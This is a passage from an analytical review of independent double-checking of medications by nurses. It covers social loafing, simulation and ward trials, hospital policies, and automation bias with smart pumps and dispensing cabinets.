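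The comparison is also rough because it treats the rates as simple counts. The researchers estimated them with statistical models, and the adjusted ratios don't quite match the rates. If the adjusted ratio of 1.11 is right, pairs found about 74% of errors overall instead of 77.7%, and the shortfall is larger.

The prediction for newer nurses also assumes that both nurses in a pair are new. Some pairs probably mixed a newer nurse with an experienced one, and such a pair should find about 90% of the errors. That is still far above 67.0%, so mixed pairs can't explain the gap.

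All these predictions assume that a pair gets credit for an error if either nurse finds it, which makes sense because one nurse who speaks up is enough to protect the patient. But if one nurse noticed the error and the other talked her out of it, the pair would presumably count as having missed it, as some did in the Douglass trial. Such cases would lower the pairs' detection rate even if both nurses had checked carefully and independently.

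### Less effort or the same blind spots?

A shortfall of 10.9 points could arise whether or not the nurses were loafing. If both nurses looked as carefully as they would have alone and each found 66.3% of the errors, a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses would bring the pair down to 77.7%. If their misses were unrelated, the same result would follow from each nurse's detection rate falling to about 53%. A fall to 60%, combined with a correlation of about 0.25, would also give 77.7%.

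Some correlation is almost inevitable because some errors are harder to see than others. If half of the planted errors are easy and a nurse finds 95% of those but only 38% of the hard half, her overall rate is about 66%, as in the trial. Two such nurses working in complete isolation would find about 81%, well below the 88.6% in the table, even though neither has become less vigilant. Difficulty varied widely in the Douglass trial, where nurses working alone found 54% of the wrong vials and 9% of the wrong doses.

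To separate effort from overlap, the researchers compared each nurse's detection rate when she checked alone with her rate as the first checker in an independent double check. Errors were equally rare in both conditions, and the first checker had heard nothing from the second, so priming couldn't affect her. The difference was that she knew someone would check after her. The ward studies lacked this comparison, which matters because a pair can do worse than one person if the first checker slackens.

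The researchers found evidence of social loafing, mainly among the newer nurses. These nurses detected 73.0% of errors when checking alone. That rate was 26.0% higher than their rate as first checkers, so they must have detected roughly 58% in that role.

Loafing on that scale would not by itself cancel the benefit of a second nurse. If two nurses each found 58% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 82%. The pairs found 67.0%, so the second nurse added only about nine points, or roughly a fifth of the errors the first had missed. The second check was apparently weaker than the first. The second nurse may have relied on the first, lacked the same knowledge, or noticed something and let it go. The trial's results don't show which, but because the checks were independent, the second nurse should not have been repeating what the first had told her.

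The newer nurses' loafing fits the trust in senior colleagues that nurses in the English focus groups described, although the focus group nurses were talking mostly about second checkers.

Still, the number of errors found doesn't measure how hard nurses looked. Cymek's experiments tracked how much of each image people searched, and the first inspectors did not search less than people working alone. A newer nurse might search just as long with a colleague present but be distracted, feel less sure of herself, or hesitate to raise a doubt in front of the colleague. Any of these would reduce the number of errors she finds, as loafing would.

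The size of the effect is uncertain too. Judging by how the two groups' rates average to the overall rate, newer nurses faced only about a third of the planted errors, or roughly 100 in each condition. With so few errors, the difference between 73% and 58% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the real loss could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

### What "10% less likely" measures

Overall, pairs in the trial detected 77.7% of planted errors and single nurses 66.3%, but Westbrook's article in Hospital + Healthcare could easily give the opposite impression. It reports that nurses were "10% less likely" to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone, and attributes this to social loafing.

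The figure makes sense if it describes individual nurses rather than pairs. The trial measured loafing by the share of errors a nurse found as first checker, and a 10% drop from 66.3% would put that share at about 60%. This fits the other results. If the newer nurses found about 58% as first checkers and supplied a third of the observations, the experienced nurses must have found about 60%, only slightly less than the 63.2% they found alone. The newer nurses would then account for most of the loafing, as the researchers reported.

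On this reading, the experienced nurses' colleagues would have caught more than half of what the first checkers missed, compared with a fifth in the newer nurses' pairs. So the patient can still be safer with two nurses even if the first checker is a little less vigilant. The 10% figure supports the claim that a colleague's check lowers a nurse's own detection rate, but not the stronger claim that double-checking lets more errors through. For the experienced nurses, the evidence is clearly against that stronger claim.

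### Where a simulation differs from a night shift

Nurses in a simulation know that they are being watched and that the exercise probably includes errors. As with the students in Berlin, being watched may reduce loafing, while having no real patient at stake may increase it. No study has compared the same nurses in simulation and in real care.

Errors were also much more common in these simulations than they are on a ward. The 2026 trial had 55 chances to detect an error per 100 doses, and nurses in Alsulami's scenarios met three or five planted errors among half a dozen doses. A nurse who has just found two errors expects a third, but on a ward she may give drugs for weeks without seeing a dangerous one. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so single nurses and pairs would probably both find a smaller share on a ward than in any of these simulations.

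Detection also depends on what the checkers are told to look at. ISMP lists a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues in which second nurses found 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with another that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. No single detection rate, whether 66% or 78%, describes what nurses will find in practice.

Researchers can also require more thorough checks than wards do. The nurses in Westbrook's trial overwhelmingly said that independent double checks were not feasible on busy wards. The 77.7% therefore comes from a better check than most patients get, and the primed checks that nurses actually do could find fewer errors. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors looked for planted errors and hazards with opioids, suggests how much staff can miss when nobody requires a thorough check. Participants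 completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the step they did most often, and only 55% noticed that the drug's strength or form was wrong.

Simulations also make it easy for nurses to find a partner, because the researcher arranges the pairs. Alsulami spent a long time matching nurses who were free at the same time, and on some days one or both could not leave their wards. He took nurses from the same area or from different ones, so some pairs had never worked together. They may therefore have had less of the trust that a "buddy" in intensive care builds up over a shift, and been less likely to agree without looking.

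None of the three simulations fully tested intensive care. Douglass and colleagues included intensive care nurses, but mixed them with emergency nurses and used a single scenario. The 2026 trial used nurses from children's hospitals, where almost every dose must be calculated from the child's weight. A nurse in adult intensive care hanging the fifth propofol syringe of the day has less to work out and less reason to expect an error. If familiarity lowers one nurse's attention and trust in a colleague lowers it further, the trial could understate loafing in adult intensive care. On the other hand, emergency and intensive care nurses handle dangerous drugs all day and may be more alert to them.

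Randomised trials on real wards avoid these artificial conditions, but errors are much harder to count in them. Koyama and colleagues describe two such trials, one of them an Australian trial from 1992 in which staff on three geriatric wards gave 129,234 doses. One ward went from double to single checking, another went from single to double, and the third double-checked throughout as a control. There were 2.12 errors per 1,000 double-checked doses and 2.98 per 1,000 single-checked ones. That is a 29% reduction, close to the 2026 trial's finding that double-checking cut missed errors by a third. But the researchers counted errors from charts and voluntary incident reports, which leave most errors out, and error rates fell on every ward during the trial, perhaps because staff knew they were taking part.

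The other trial compared hospital units that did or didn't have to double-check insulin injections for patients with diabetes. Double-checking was associated with 28% lower odds of an error. After adjusting for the same nurses giving many of the injections, the reduction was 15% (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.59 to 1.21), which could not be distinguished from no effect. The adjusted result is similar to the one in Sydney. The researchers identified errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-checking group but from medical records in the other, which probably favoured double-checking.

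A better test is under way in Britain, where a five-year programme began in January 2025 to develop a safe way of single-checking medicines and compare it with current practice (Halligan, 2025). The researchers plan a cluster trial, in which groups of staff will switch at different times and those yet to switch will serve as the comparison. They will also observe how nurses do double checks now and how many errors occur during them. The trial is meant to show whether fewer double checks save money without harming more patients. It could also show whether nurses become more vigilant when they check alone, but only if the observers record which errors the first nurse has left uncorrected before her colleague arrives.

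## What keeps two checkers attentive, and when is one check better?

A hospital that doubts its double checks can try to improve them or stop requiring most of them. Researchers have tested few of the possible improvements, and they have usually counted completed checks instead of measuring how carefully nurses looked. One American intensive care unit stopped requiring most double checks and saw no increase in the errors its staff reported, but several things besides complacency could explain that.

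### Keeping the answer from the second nurse

If the second nurse works out the heparin rate from the order and the bag before she looks at the pump, nobody has suggested 28.8 to her. Calculating separately therefore removes priming, but it doesn't remove loafing, because both nurses still know that a colleague will check. That may be why independent checks in the 2026 trial produced only about half the expected gain, and none for nurses with less than five years' experience.

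ISMP cites a 2016 study in which a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential to a good double check, while three-quarters preferred to check together. ISMP's example of an independent check is a chemotherapy dose that a pharmacist calculates, prepares and compares with the order, and that a nurse later recalculates from scratch. The two work in different places, so they don't have to make an effort to hide the answer from each other. Their training also differs, which should make them less likely to miss the same error than two intensive-care nurses at one bed.

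Zhao and colleagues suggest that a computer system could keep the two nurses' calculations separate. Each nurse would enter her own figure, and the system would flag any difference. In the heparin case, one nurse would enter 28.8 and the other 14.4, and they would have to find out why before starting the infusion. The hospital would also know what the first nurse had concluded before her colleague arrived, a record the ward studies lacked. The system couldn't help if both nurses misread the same label, and nurses in a hurry could agree on a number before typing it.

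### Signatures and feedback

One reason hospitals ask both checkers to sign is to make each feel accountable, which should counter diffusion of responsibility. Zhao and colleagues describe an inexpensive way to record the check at an American rehabilitation hospital. The nurse who verified an insulin dose signed a half-inch sticker, and the nurse giving the dose put it on the patient's chart. Recorded double checks rose from 65 of 187 doses to 167 of 230 about four weeks later. But the project counted only signatures. Some nurses had probably already been checking without recording it, and others may have started signing without checking.

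Enforcing double checks more strictly can backfire. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes a system at Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan. When a nurse scanned a drug that needed a double check, her computer locked until a second nurse signed. Finding that nurse took 2 to 32 minutes, averaging 7.5, and recording the check took another 5 to 8.5 minutes. A colleague who knows that the computer will stay locked until she signs has a reason to hurry.

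Konwinski and colleagues explain this with the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, the idea that people choose, mostly without noticing, between being fast and being careful. They think the lock led nurses to favour speed, though they timed the checks and did not measure how careful the nurses were.

Individual feedback has the best laboratory evidence of any remedy for loafing. In the Berlin experiments, people who expected feedback on their own results worked as hard as people working alone. None of the hospital projects that Zhao and colleagues reviewed tried individual feedback in that form. The closest one showed staff a weekly chart of how often the whole team completed its checks. That may not be enough, because people in the Berlin experiments who expected only a team evaluation slackened.

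On a ward, nobody knows which errors a nurse has missed. Training simulations avoid this problem because the organisers plant the errors. In an exercise like *Opioid Room of Horrors*, they could privately tell each nurse how many errors she found alone and how many she found when a colleague was going to check after her. She would also see dangerous errors more often than she does at work, which might help with the separate problem of rare errors.

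### Reminders, training and checklists

Only four of the 14 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed tested ways of getting nurses to follow double-checking rules.

| Setting | What the hospital introduced | How researchers measured checking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation units, United States | Stickers to sign, teaching, posters | Audit of insulin charts | 35% | 72% |
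| Neonatal intensive care, Malaysia | Feedback, lectures, posters, a written procedure | Hidden observers, who watched 188 doses and later 169 | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Anaesthesia for scans at a children's hospital, United States | Meetings, reminders, weekly charts, a check built into the pause before each procedure | A form for tracking checks of pump settings | 0% | 90% |
| A 3,200-bed hospital, China | A two-person rule for high-alert drugs, with barcode tracking and audits | Inspections and nursing records | Not given | 100% |

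The Malaysian nurses had lectures, posters and a new procedure, but a year after the first observations they had almost stopped checking each other's calculations. The researchers blamed a shortage of free colleagues and nurses' reluctance to interrupt busy ones. Several other steps in giving drugs improved over the same period, so the teaching had some effect, but it couldn't fix the shortage of colleagues free to check.

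This was also the only one of the four studies that relied on hidden observers. The 100% figure from China comes from inspections and records, and in Sydney nurses completed nearly all their required checks but did hardly any of them independently. A hospital that relied on signatures could therefore conclude that its training had worked even though the quality of the checks hadn't changed.

The American anaesthesia team had a result that was more directly relevant to patients. After 24 rounds of small changes, its second checkers caught four wrong pump settings before the drug reached anybody. Nobody had checked the pumps this way before, so some of those errors might otherwise have got through. But the first person may also have been a little less careful once a second check was certain, which the team couldn't detect.

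None of the four studies had a comparison group without the new measures, and none reported whether patients came to less harm. The three that gave figures from before and after combined several measures, so no one can separate the effect of the posters from that of the stickers. Zhao and colleagues call the evaluations limited and inconsistent. The evidence on vigilance is, if anything, weaker, because all four studies measured whether a check took place rather than how attentive the checkers were.

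Checklists have better evidence, which comes from a simulation. In *Checking it twice* (White, Trbovich and colleagues, 2010), chemotherapy nurses looked for four kinds of error, and they found far more wrong-patient errors with the checklist that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. ISMP concludes that a checklist should name the exact items to compare. For the heparin infusion, "check the label against the order" would have a nurse read the word "heparin" twice, while "total units, total volume, units per millilitre" would draw her attention to the 250 millilitres on the bag, where she expects 500.

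This remedy addresses automatic checking, and it should help a nurse working alone as much as it helps a pair. ISMP warns that nurses can also tick off a detailed list without thinking.

Some emergency departments appoint one nurse as the designated checker for high-alert drugs. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* reports interviews with 15 such checkers and 11 of the nurses whose drugs they checked. One interviewee thought the role should go to someone experienced, who would notice more details. The 2026 trial gives this some support, because experienced nurses gained most from checking in pairs. Choosing one person in advance also makes clear who does the second check. But interviews can't show whether designated checkers catch more errors, and a nurse who has an expert check every high-alert drug has more reason than usual to rely on the expert.

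### Fewer checks, done properly

Limiting double checks to a few dangerous drugs and tasks, as ISMP advises, should leave nurses time for each check and keep it from becoming automatic. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) quotes a warning from ISMP's Canadian counterpart that requiring too many checks may cause "checking fatigue". If double checks are rarely required, the requirement may also alert nurses to danger, as it did for two-thirds of the Swiss cancer nurses.

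ISMP advises hospitals to choose which checks to keep by asking what error each one should catch and whether something else already catches it. For example, when chemotherapy doses are based on body surface area, the prescriber calculates the area, the computer recalculates it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists confirm it. A bedside nurse who calculates it again adds almost nothing, while nobody may have checked that the drug is due in this cycle and on this day of treatment.

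Restricting double checks to high-risk doses lets through some errors that checking every dose would catch, and ISMP doesn't calculate how many. Suppose that 1,000 doses contain 20 errors before the second check, and that four of those errors are among 200 high-risk doses. If nurses check every dose hurriedly and catch a fifth of the errors, they stop four, of which on average fewer than one is high-risk. If they check only the high-risk doses and catch half of the errors there, they stop two, both high-risk. Restricting the checks therefore stops about one more high-risk error but misses about three minor errors that the hurried checks would have caught.

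Most hospitals would accept that trade. But it depends on the second check catching half of errors instead of a fifth, roughly the shares that second nurses caught in the more experienced and the newer pairs, respectively, in the 2026 trial. Nobody has shown that a shorter list of drugs produces that improvement. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* counts only two of the 13 studies in Koyama's review as tests of selective checking. When the Michigan hospital shortened its list, its nurses were pleased, but the error rate didn't noticeably change.

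### An intensive care unit that went back to one nurse

The Michigan hospital had run at least four projects in five years to get nurses to do independent double checks properly, but errors did not change appreciably. After a drug error in its children's intensive care unit in summer 2019, a specialist in how people work with equipment and each other led another investigation. Staff found so many obstacles to the double check that they began to question whether it was worth doing.

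The unit then let one nurse check and give drugs that had required two nurses, though nurses could still ask a colleague whenever they had a question. The change did not apply to chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition or fats, which had their own staffing and procedures, or to patients in cardiac intensive care. The unit therefore still required double-checks for some drugs.

Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, compared periods of double and single checking over 40 months, covering 37,968 doses of high-risk drugs given to 4,417 patients. The rate of reported errors with these drugs did not differ significantly between the two periods, and neither did deaths or length of stay. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average and a single check 1.94. At about 31 such doses a day, double checking took roughly four more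 hours of work a day.

The first results had looked better. In 2021, Konwinski and colleagues reported that the error rate had fallen from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year of single checking. If those rates refer to all the high-risk doses, about 11,400 a year, they mean about 138 reports before the change and 89 after it. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Either the improvement faded or the two analyses counted errors differently. People also tend to act when things have been unusually bad, so an improvement that starts just after a bad error can be a return to normal.

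The bigger weakness is that the study counted only the errors staff reported, and most errors go unreported. Single checking also removes a colleague who might have noticed and reported a mistake the nurse missed, such as a wrongly set pump. Errors in Michigan could therefore have risen while the number of reports stayed flat.

Other things changed over the 40 months. The first year of single checking ended by July 2021, so it overlapped with the pandemic, which may have altered the mix of patients and staff. Dropping the second nurse also meant dropping the computer lock, which Patient Safety Solutions suspects contributed to errors by delaying drugs and tying up computers. The organization also says that computers probably did most of the calculations and that barcode scanning did part of the second nurse's job.

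Konwinski and colleagues go further than their data when they attribute the equal error rates in Michigan to loafing. They write that a nurse is more likely to make an error if a second nurse is there, and that nothing in the literature supports applying engineering redundancy to people. But some pairs in the Berlin experiments found far more targets than people working alone. In Michigan, nobody measured how carefully the first nurse checked in either period, and equal error rates alone can't show loafing.

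The study gives managers a useful example. A unit with modern equipment dropped a slow and unpopular check for most high-risk drugs, still let nurses ask for help, and saw no obvious harm in more than three years of data.

### Should any double check be compulsory?

Westbrook, who led the 2026 trial, argued in Hospital + Healthcare in May 2026 that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites the Sydney ward study, in which required checks made no clear difference to errors, and the Michigan results. She also argues that nurses could use the time for other work, such as watching for patients who are getting worse. Patients may wait longer for antibiotics or pain relief while a nurse looks for a colleague. She has helped form a coalition of children's hospitals, clinicians, policymakers and consumers to end the requirement.

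Westbrook puts the national cost of double-checking at around 5 million Australian dollars a day. That would equal the cost at about 400 hospitals the size of the children's hospital for which she gives 4.5 million a year, so the figure is probably too high. Even if it is several times too high, the time spent is still considerable. The trial's conclusion, that independent double checks may not suit every situation, was more cautious than the article. Experienced nurses also found many more errors with these checks.

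In its reply to the Koyama review, ISMP defends a small number of compulsory double checks. All seven studies that compared errors with and without a double check found fewer with one, though many of the differences were small or uncertain. If double checks had no effect, all seven studies would favor them by chance less than 1% of the time. But the studies may share a bias, because several relied on staff to report their own errors. ISMP has a better argument about harm. Koyama and colleagues doubted that double checks prevent much harm because few errors hurt anybody, and ISMP answers that this is a reason to check the few drugs with which errors do cause harm.

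Neither Westbrook nor ISMP wants two nurses to check every dose, and both want a nurse who is unsure to ask a colleague. They disagree about what should happen when the nurse has no doubts. A nurse who mistakes her heparin bag for the weaker one, for example, has no reason to call anyone over. Under Westbrook's proposal, she would give twice the intended dose unless her own check or a machine stopped her. Under ISMP's, a colleague would have to look. A compulsory check can therefore catch errors that the nurse doesn't suspect, which an optional check can't, provided that the colleague really looks.

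But a compulsory check can't make up for not thinking. Patient Safety Solutions describes a nurse who gave a patient 100 units of insulin, as ordered, when the doctor had meant 10. The barcode scan had found no mismatch. Afterwards she suspected the dose was wrong, so she tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the drop. A second nurse who compared the syringe with the order would have approved the 100 units too. One nurse who asked whether the dose made sense before injecting it would have done better than two who only checked that it matched the order.

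The case for a single check is strongest when the second nurse would only repeat a comparison that a computer has already made, when waiting for her would delay an urgent drug, or when the first nurse relies heavily on her. It is weakest when someone has programmed a pump by hand to give a drug that can kill, and Patient Safety Solutions and ISMP would both keep the second nurse in that case. In November 2026, ISMP (2026) gave an award to Kaweah Health, a Californian hospital. Its system alerts the bedside nurse and a chemotherapy-trained colleague when an oral cancer drug needs an independent double check, so the second checker at least knows the drug.

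### Eighty-two English policies

Hospitals have answered this question very differently. For *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) used freedom of information requests to collect the drug policies of English hospital trusts. Of the 118 trusts they asked, 94 replied and 82 sent usable documents.

| What needs a double check | Policies | Share |
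|---|---|---|
| Some or all controlled drugs | 82 | 100% |
| Doses that need a complex calculation | 64 | 78% |
| Medicines for children | 64 | 78% |
| Intravenous medicines | 63 | 77% |
| Chemotherapy or other cell-killing drugs | 48 | 59% |
| Other injections, such as those into muscle | 38 | 46% |
| Intravenous fluids | 31 | 38% |

Policies also used the same terms for different rules. Few defined a "complex" calculation, and the age cutoff for children varied. Some trusts required a second practitioner for every kind of insulin, some only when a nurse drew it from a vial, and some let the patient be the second checker. Of the 82 policies, 52 mentioned that the check must be independent, but only 21 explained how to make it independent or why that matters.

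Halligan and colleagues also surveyed the trusts' medication safety officers, who promote the reporting of drug errors, and 48 of 123 replied. Two said nurses always followed the policy, and the most common answer was "some of the time". One thought a truly accountable second checker should also sign the electronic record, but reported that nurses there considered the extra login too slow. Another wanted single checks for ready-mixed intravenous drugs so that nurses would take the checks on riskier drugs more seriously. These officers don't do the checks themselves, and those who replied may be the ones who worry most about double-checking.

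### Why the rule survives

Halligan and colleagues think the variation reflects the way the rules grew. After an error with an intravenous fluid, for example, a trust adds fluids to the list of things that two nurses must check. Each addition responds to a real event and seems too sensible to need testing. Trusts have had different errors, so their lists differ. Nothing similar prompts a trust to take an item off its list, because no incident report is filed when a second check had no error to catch.

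Managers also risk more blame for dropping a double-checking rule than for keeping it. If a nurse gives twice the intended dose of heparin the month after a hospital drops its rule, investigators will ask who dropped it, but few people will blame the rule when a patient waits half an hour for a drug because no second nurse is free. A manager who wants to avoid criticism will therefore keep the rule, whether or not it prevents more harm than it causes.

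Nurses value double-checking for reasons besides catching errors. Halligan and colleagues suggest that reassurance from a colleague may support nurses' wellbeing, which other research has linked to safer care. But the same reassurance could make the first nurse less careful. ISMP notes that staff tend to think the number of checks on their own unit is exactly right, and Schwappach and colleagues found that hardly any of the Swiss cancer nurses they surveyed wanted fewer. For controlled drugs, a second person also makes theft harder, so a hospital might keep that check even if it never caught a wrong dose.

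Attitudes may be easier to change than policies. In Michigan, 58% of the nurses favoured single checking before they heard the team's arguments, and 91% did straight afterwards, before they had tried it. The increase shows that the talk was persuasive, but not whether its arguments were correct.

Proving that a hospital can safely drop the rule is much harder. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that switched to single checking for drugs including insulin and concentrated potassium. Staff reported four errors in seven months, and five in the same months a year earlier. If nurses gave similar numbers of doses in both periods, those counts are consistent with anything from an 84% fall in reported errors to nearly four times as many.

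## Do people lean on automated safeguards as they lean on colleagues?

If a hospital stops requiring a second nurse to check drugs, the first nurse may come to rely on the machines that check them instead. People who checked after a robot inspector in a Berlin experiment seem to have done much the same, but results with clinicians vary. Radiologists often accepted wrong advice that they thought came from a computer, while pharmacists and intensive-care doctors rejected most of it. Unlike a colleague, a machine doesn't check less carefully because a nurse will check after it, but it can repeat the same mistake for every patient.

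### What the machines can and can't detect

ISMP's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* (2016) lists automated checks at almost every stage between the doctor's order and the patient. Three of these checks matter most to a nurse giving a drug.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated dispensing cabinet | A locked drug store on the ward, which shows the nurse the drugs the pharmacy has entered for each patient | A drug that nobody has entered for this patient | A wrong entry by the pharmacy, and anything that happens after the nurse takes the drug |
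| Barcode scanning | Compares the codes on the drug and the patient's wristband with the electronic record | The wrong patient or the wrong drug | A wrong order in the record, and a pump set by hand to the wrong rate |
| Smart pump | Calculates the rate and compares the dose with limits in a "drug library" that the hospital has set up | A dose outside the limits | A wrong dose within the limits, and a bag of the wrong strength |

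Suppose the nurse who mistakes the strength of her heparin bag uses a smart pump. She selects the weaker bag from the pump's drug library and enters the ordered dose, 18 units per kilogram per hour. The pump calculates a rate of 28.8 millilitres an hour and displays a dose of 18, but the patient gets 36 because the bag is twice as strong as the one she selected. The pump raises no alarm because it does not measure what the bag contains.

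A pump linked to the patient's record could prevent this error if scanning the bag set the concentration automatically. But only 9% to 15% of American hospitals have linked the two, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026).

Nurses also bypass the checks. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, analysed 35,738 infusions given in five intensive care units in Bogotá in 2023, the units' first full year with a new monitoring system. Staff used the drug library for 66% of the infusions and ran the rest in a basic mode, in which the pump has no record of the drug and so can't apply limits for it.

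The system also recorded 9,995 overrides of soft limits, which were warnings staff could dismiss, and 5,589 blocks at hard limits, which they couldn't pass. One attempt would have given midazolam at 200 milligrams an hour, when the maximum was 15. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the hard limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280.

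An entry of 280 is almost certainly a slip, and the pump may well have saved a life. An entry of 0.9 could be deliberate treatment of a very sick patient. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues count the blocks as prevented errors, which probably overstates the benefit. The overrides also show that nurses don't always obey these machines. Analysts for the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found 583 reports, over two years, of medication errors that resulted from staff overriding a machine's check.

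### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it is usually right, as when a nurse doesn't look closely at the heparin bag because the pump has raised no alarm. Automation bias means trusting a machine over information that contradicts it, even when that information is correct. For example, a nurse works out that the rate should be 14.4, sees 28.8 on the pump and decides that her own calculation must be wrong.

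Complacency makes a nurse less likely to notice an error, whereas automation bias leads her to dismiss one she has already noticed, much as a junior nurse may drop a correct suspicion because a senior colleague seems sure. Getting nurses to look harder should therefore help with complacency, but it won't help a nurse who has seen the discrepancy and believes the machine.

ISMP describes automation bias and automation complacency as closely linked and overlapping, and it can be hard to tell which one caused an error. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors when they act on wrong information or advice from the machine. ISMP attributes both kinds to automation bias, although a nurse who waits for a warning that never comes could just as well be called complacent.

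The article gives three causes. People tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, they overestimate how well machines analyse information, and they put in less effort or hand over responsibility when a machine is doing the same task. Similarly, nurses doing a double check may accept a suggested answer, trust a senior colleague too much or put in less effort. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016) also suggests that similar factors may cause complacency in double checks.

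Reviews of health research that ISMP cites found that clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a machine's wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Wrong output also raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. These figures cover commission errors, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, and don't measure how often clinicians stop looking because the machine gives no alert.

### Dilantin, diltiazem and a cabinet display

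ISMP Canada analysed an error that clearly shows automation bias. A doctor admitted an elderly patient with new seizures and handwrote an order for 300 milligrams of Dilantin (phenytoin, which prevents seizures) every evening. The pharmacy was about to close, so a staff member entered the order in its computer to let nurses get the drug from the ward's dispensing cabinet overnight.

To find a drug, staff typed its first three letters and chose from a list that mixed brand and generic names. This staff member typed "dil", was interrupted, and on returning chose 300 milligrams of diltiazem, a heart drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the pulse.

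| Step | Based on | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor writes the order | The patient's condition | Dilantin |
| Pharmacy staff member enters the order | The written order | Diltiazem |
| Cabinet displays the drug | The pharmacy's entry | Diltiazem |
| Nurse copies the order into the ward's medication record, checked and cosigned | The written order | Dilantin |
| Another nurse takes the drug from the cabinet | The medication record and the cabinet display | Diltiazem |

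At least four people and two computer systems were involved between the diagnosis and the dose. The ward's check of the paperwork worked, so the medication record was correct. The nurse who went to the cabinet noticed that the display differed from the record, but accepted the display and gave the diltiazem. By the next morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse, and staff discovered the error.

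Each step relied on the one before it. The cabinet displayed whatever the pharmacy had entered, without comparing it with the order. The nurse treated the display as conclusive, although it only showed what one person had chosen from a list. The medication record was the better source because a nurse had verified it against the doctor's order, but it was handwritten, and the display may have looked like the pharmacy's considered decision.

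Neither account explains what the nurse was thinking. A nurse who assumed that diltiazem was the generic name for Dilantin, or that the pharmacy had deliberately changed the drug, would have made the same choice without special trust in computers. Patient Safety Solutions points out that the order didn't include the reason for the drug. If it had, the nurse would have had reason to question a heart drug for a patient with seizures.

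ISMP also blames automation bias for the pharmacy's mistake, because the staff member accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the computer. This is less convincing, since choosing the wrong line after an interruption is an ordinary slip and the computer hadn't recommended anything. The slip put the wrong drug on the screen, but the patient was still safe until the nurse trusted the screen over the record.

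In the near miss with 100 units of insulin, the doctor had misread "U-100", which describes insulin's strength, as a dose. The barcode scan and the electronic record matched because both depended on the resulting wrong order, so they could look like two separate checks.

### A robot as the first inspector

Incidents like these can't show whether people check less carefully because a machine has already checked. Cymek and colleagues tested this in *Lean back or lean in?* with 44 students and analysed data from 42 of them. The students looked for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards, which took about 90 minutes. As in Cymek's mammogram experiment, the software recorded where each person looked and for how long.

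Half of the participants worked alone. The researchers told the others they were in a team with Panda, an industrial robot arm they had watched moving a camera over trays of boards. These participants saw pictures with marks said to be Panda's, and their job was to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The researchers had placed the marks themselves, and the robot inspected nothing. The marks covered every defect in the first 240 pictures and all but five in the last 80.

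| | Alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of the five defects the robot missed | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Share found | 85% | 66% |

The two groups searched for the same length of time, about 19 seconds per picture at the start and 11 at the end, and both uncovered around 90% of each board. Afterwards, both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search and done a very good job, and they said they had felt responsible for it. The groups' answers didn't differ significantly.

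Cymek and colleagues think that the students who followed the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, timing nurses' checks or asking nurses about them would not reveal the problem on a ward. A nurse could scan the drug, look at the pump screen for the usual few seconds, sincerely report that she had checked, and still miss a wrong rate.

The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak. Nobody measured mental effort, and the result depends on five defects per person. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which looks only for a drop in performance. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The researchers had predicted the drop, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the finding needs repeating with more people.

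The students who followed the robot were less attentive than people working alone, but they still missed far fewer defects. The robot missed five of the 96 defects in the experiment, and the students who followed it let an average of 1.7 through. People working alone found about 80% of the defects, so they missed roughly 19. Had the students who followed the robot stayed as alert as those working alone, they would have missed only about 0.8, so inattention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

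It isn't clear that people relax more after a robot than after a person. In Cymek's mammogram experiment, second inspectors who saw marks supposedly made by a human colleague found about as many unmarked targets as people working alone. That was a different and harder search, so the two results can't be compared directly. Cymek and colleagues also describe an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) in which the same people filled gift bags alone and with either a human or a robot partner. Performance was the same in all conditions, although people with the robot tended to report the least effort.

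### What intensive-care staff expect from an AI pump

Intensive care may soon have pumps that do much more than enforce limits. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) rate infusion pumps from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation) and place today's smart pumps at level 2. A level 5 pump would measure a patient's blood sugar continuously, learn how that patient responds to insulin and adjust the rate itself.

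In 2019, Sujan, White and colleagues interviewed 26 people about such a pump for *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022). They were 13 staff members and four former intensive-care patients from one English hospital, five technology developers and four regulators. The interviewers described a diabetic patient with sepsis who needed insulin. A nurse starting such an infusion by hand first checks about 70 pieces of information. In the automated versions of this scenario, barcodes replace those checks and the pump starts without anyone's final confirmation.

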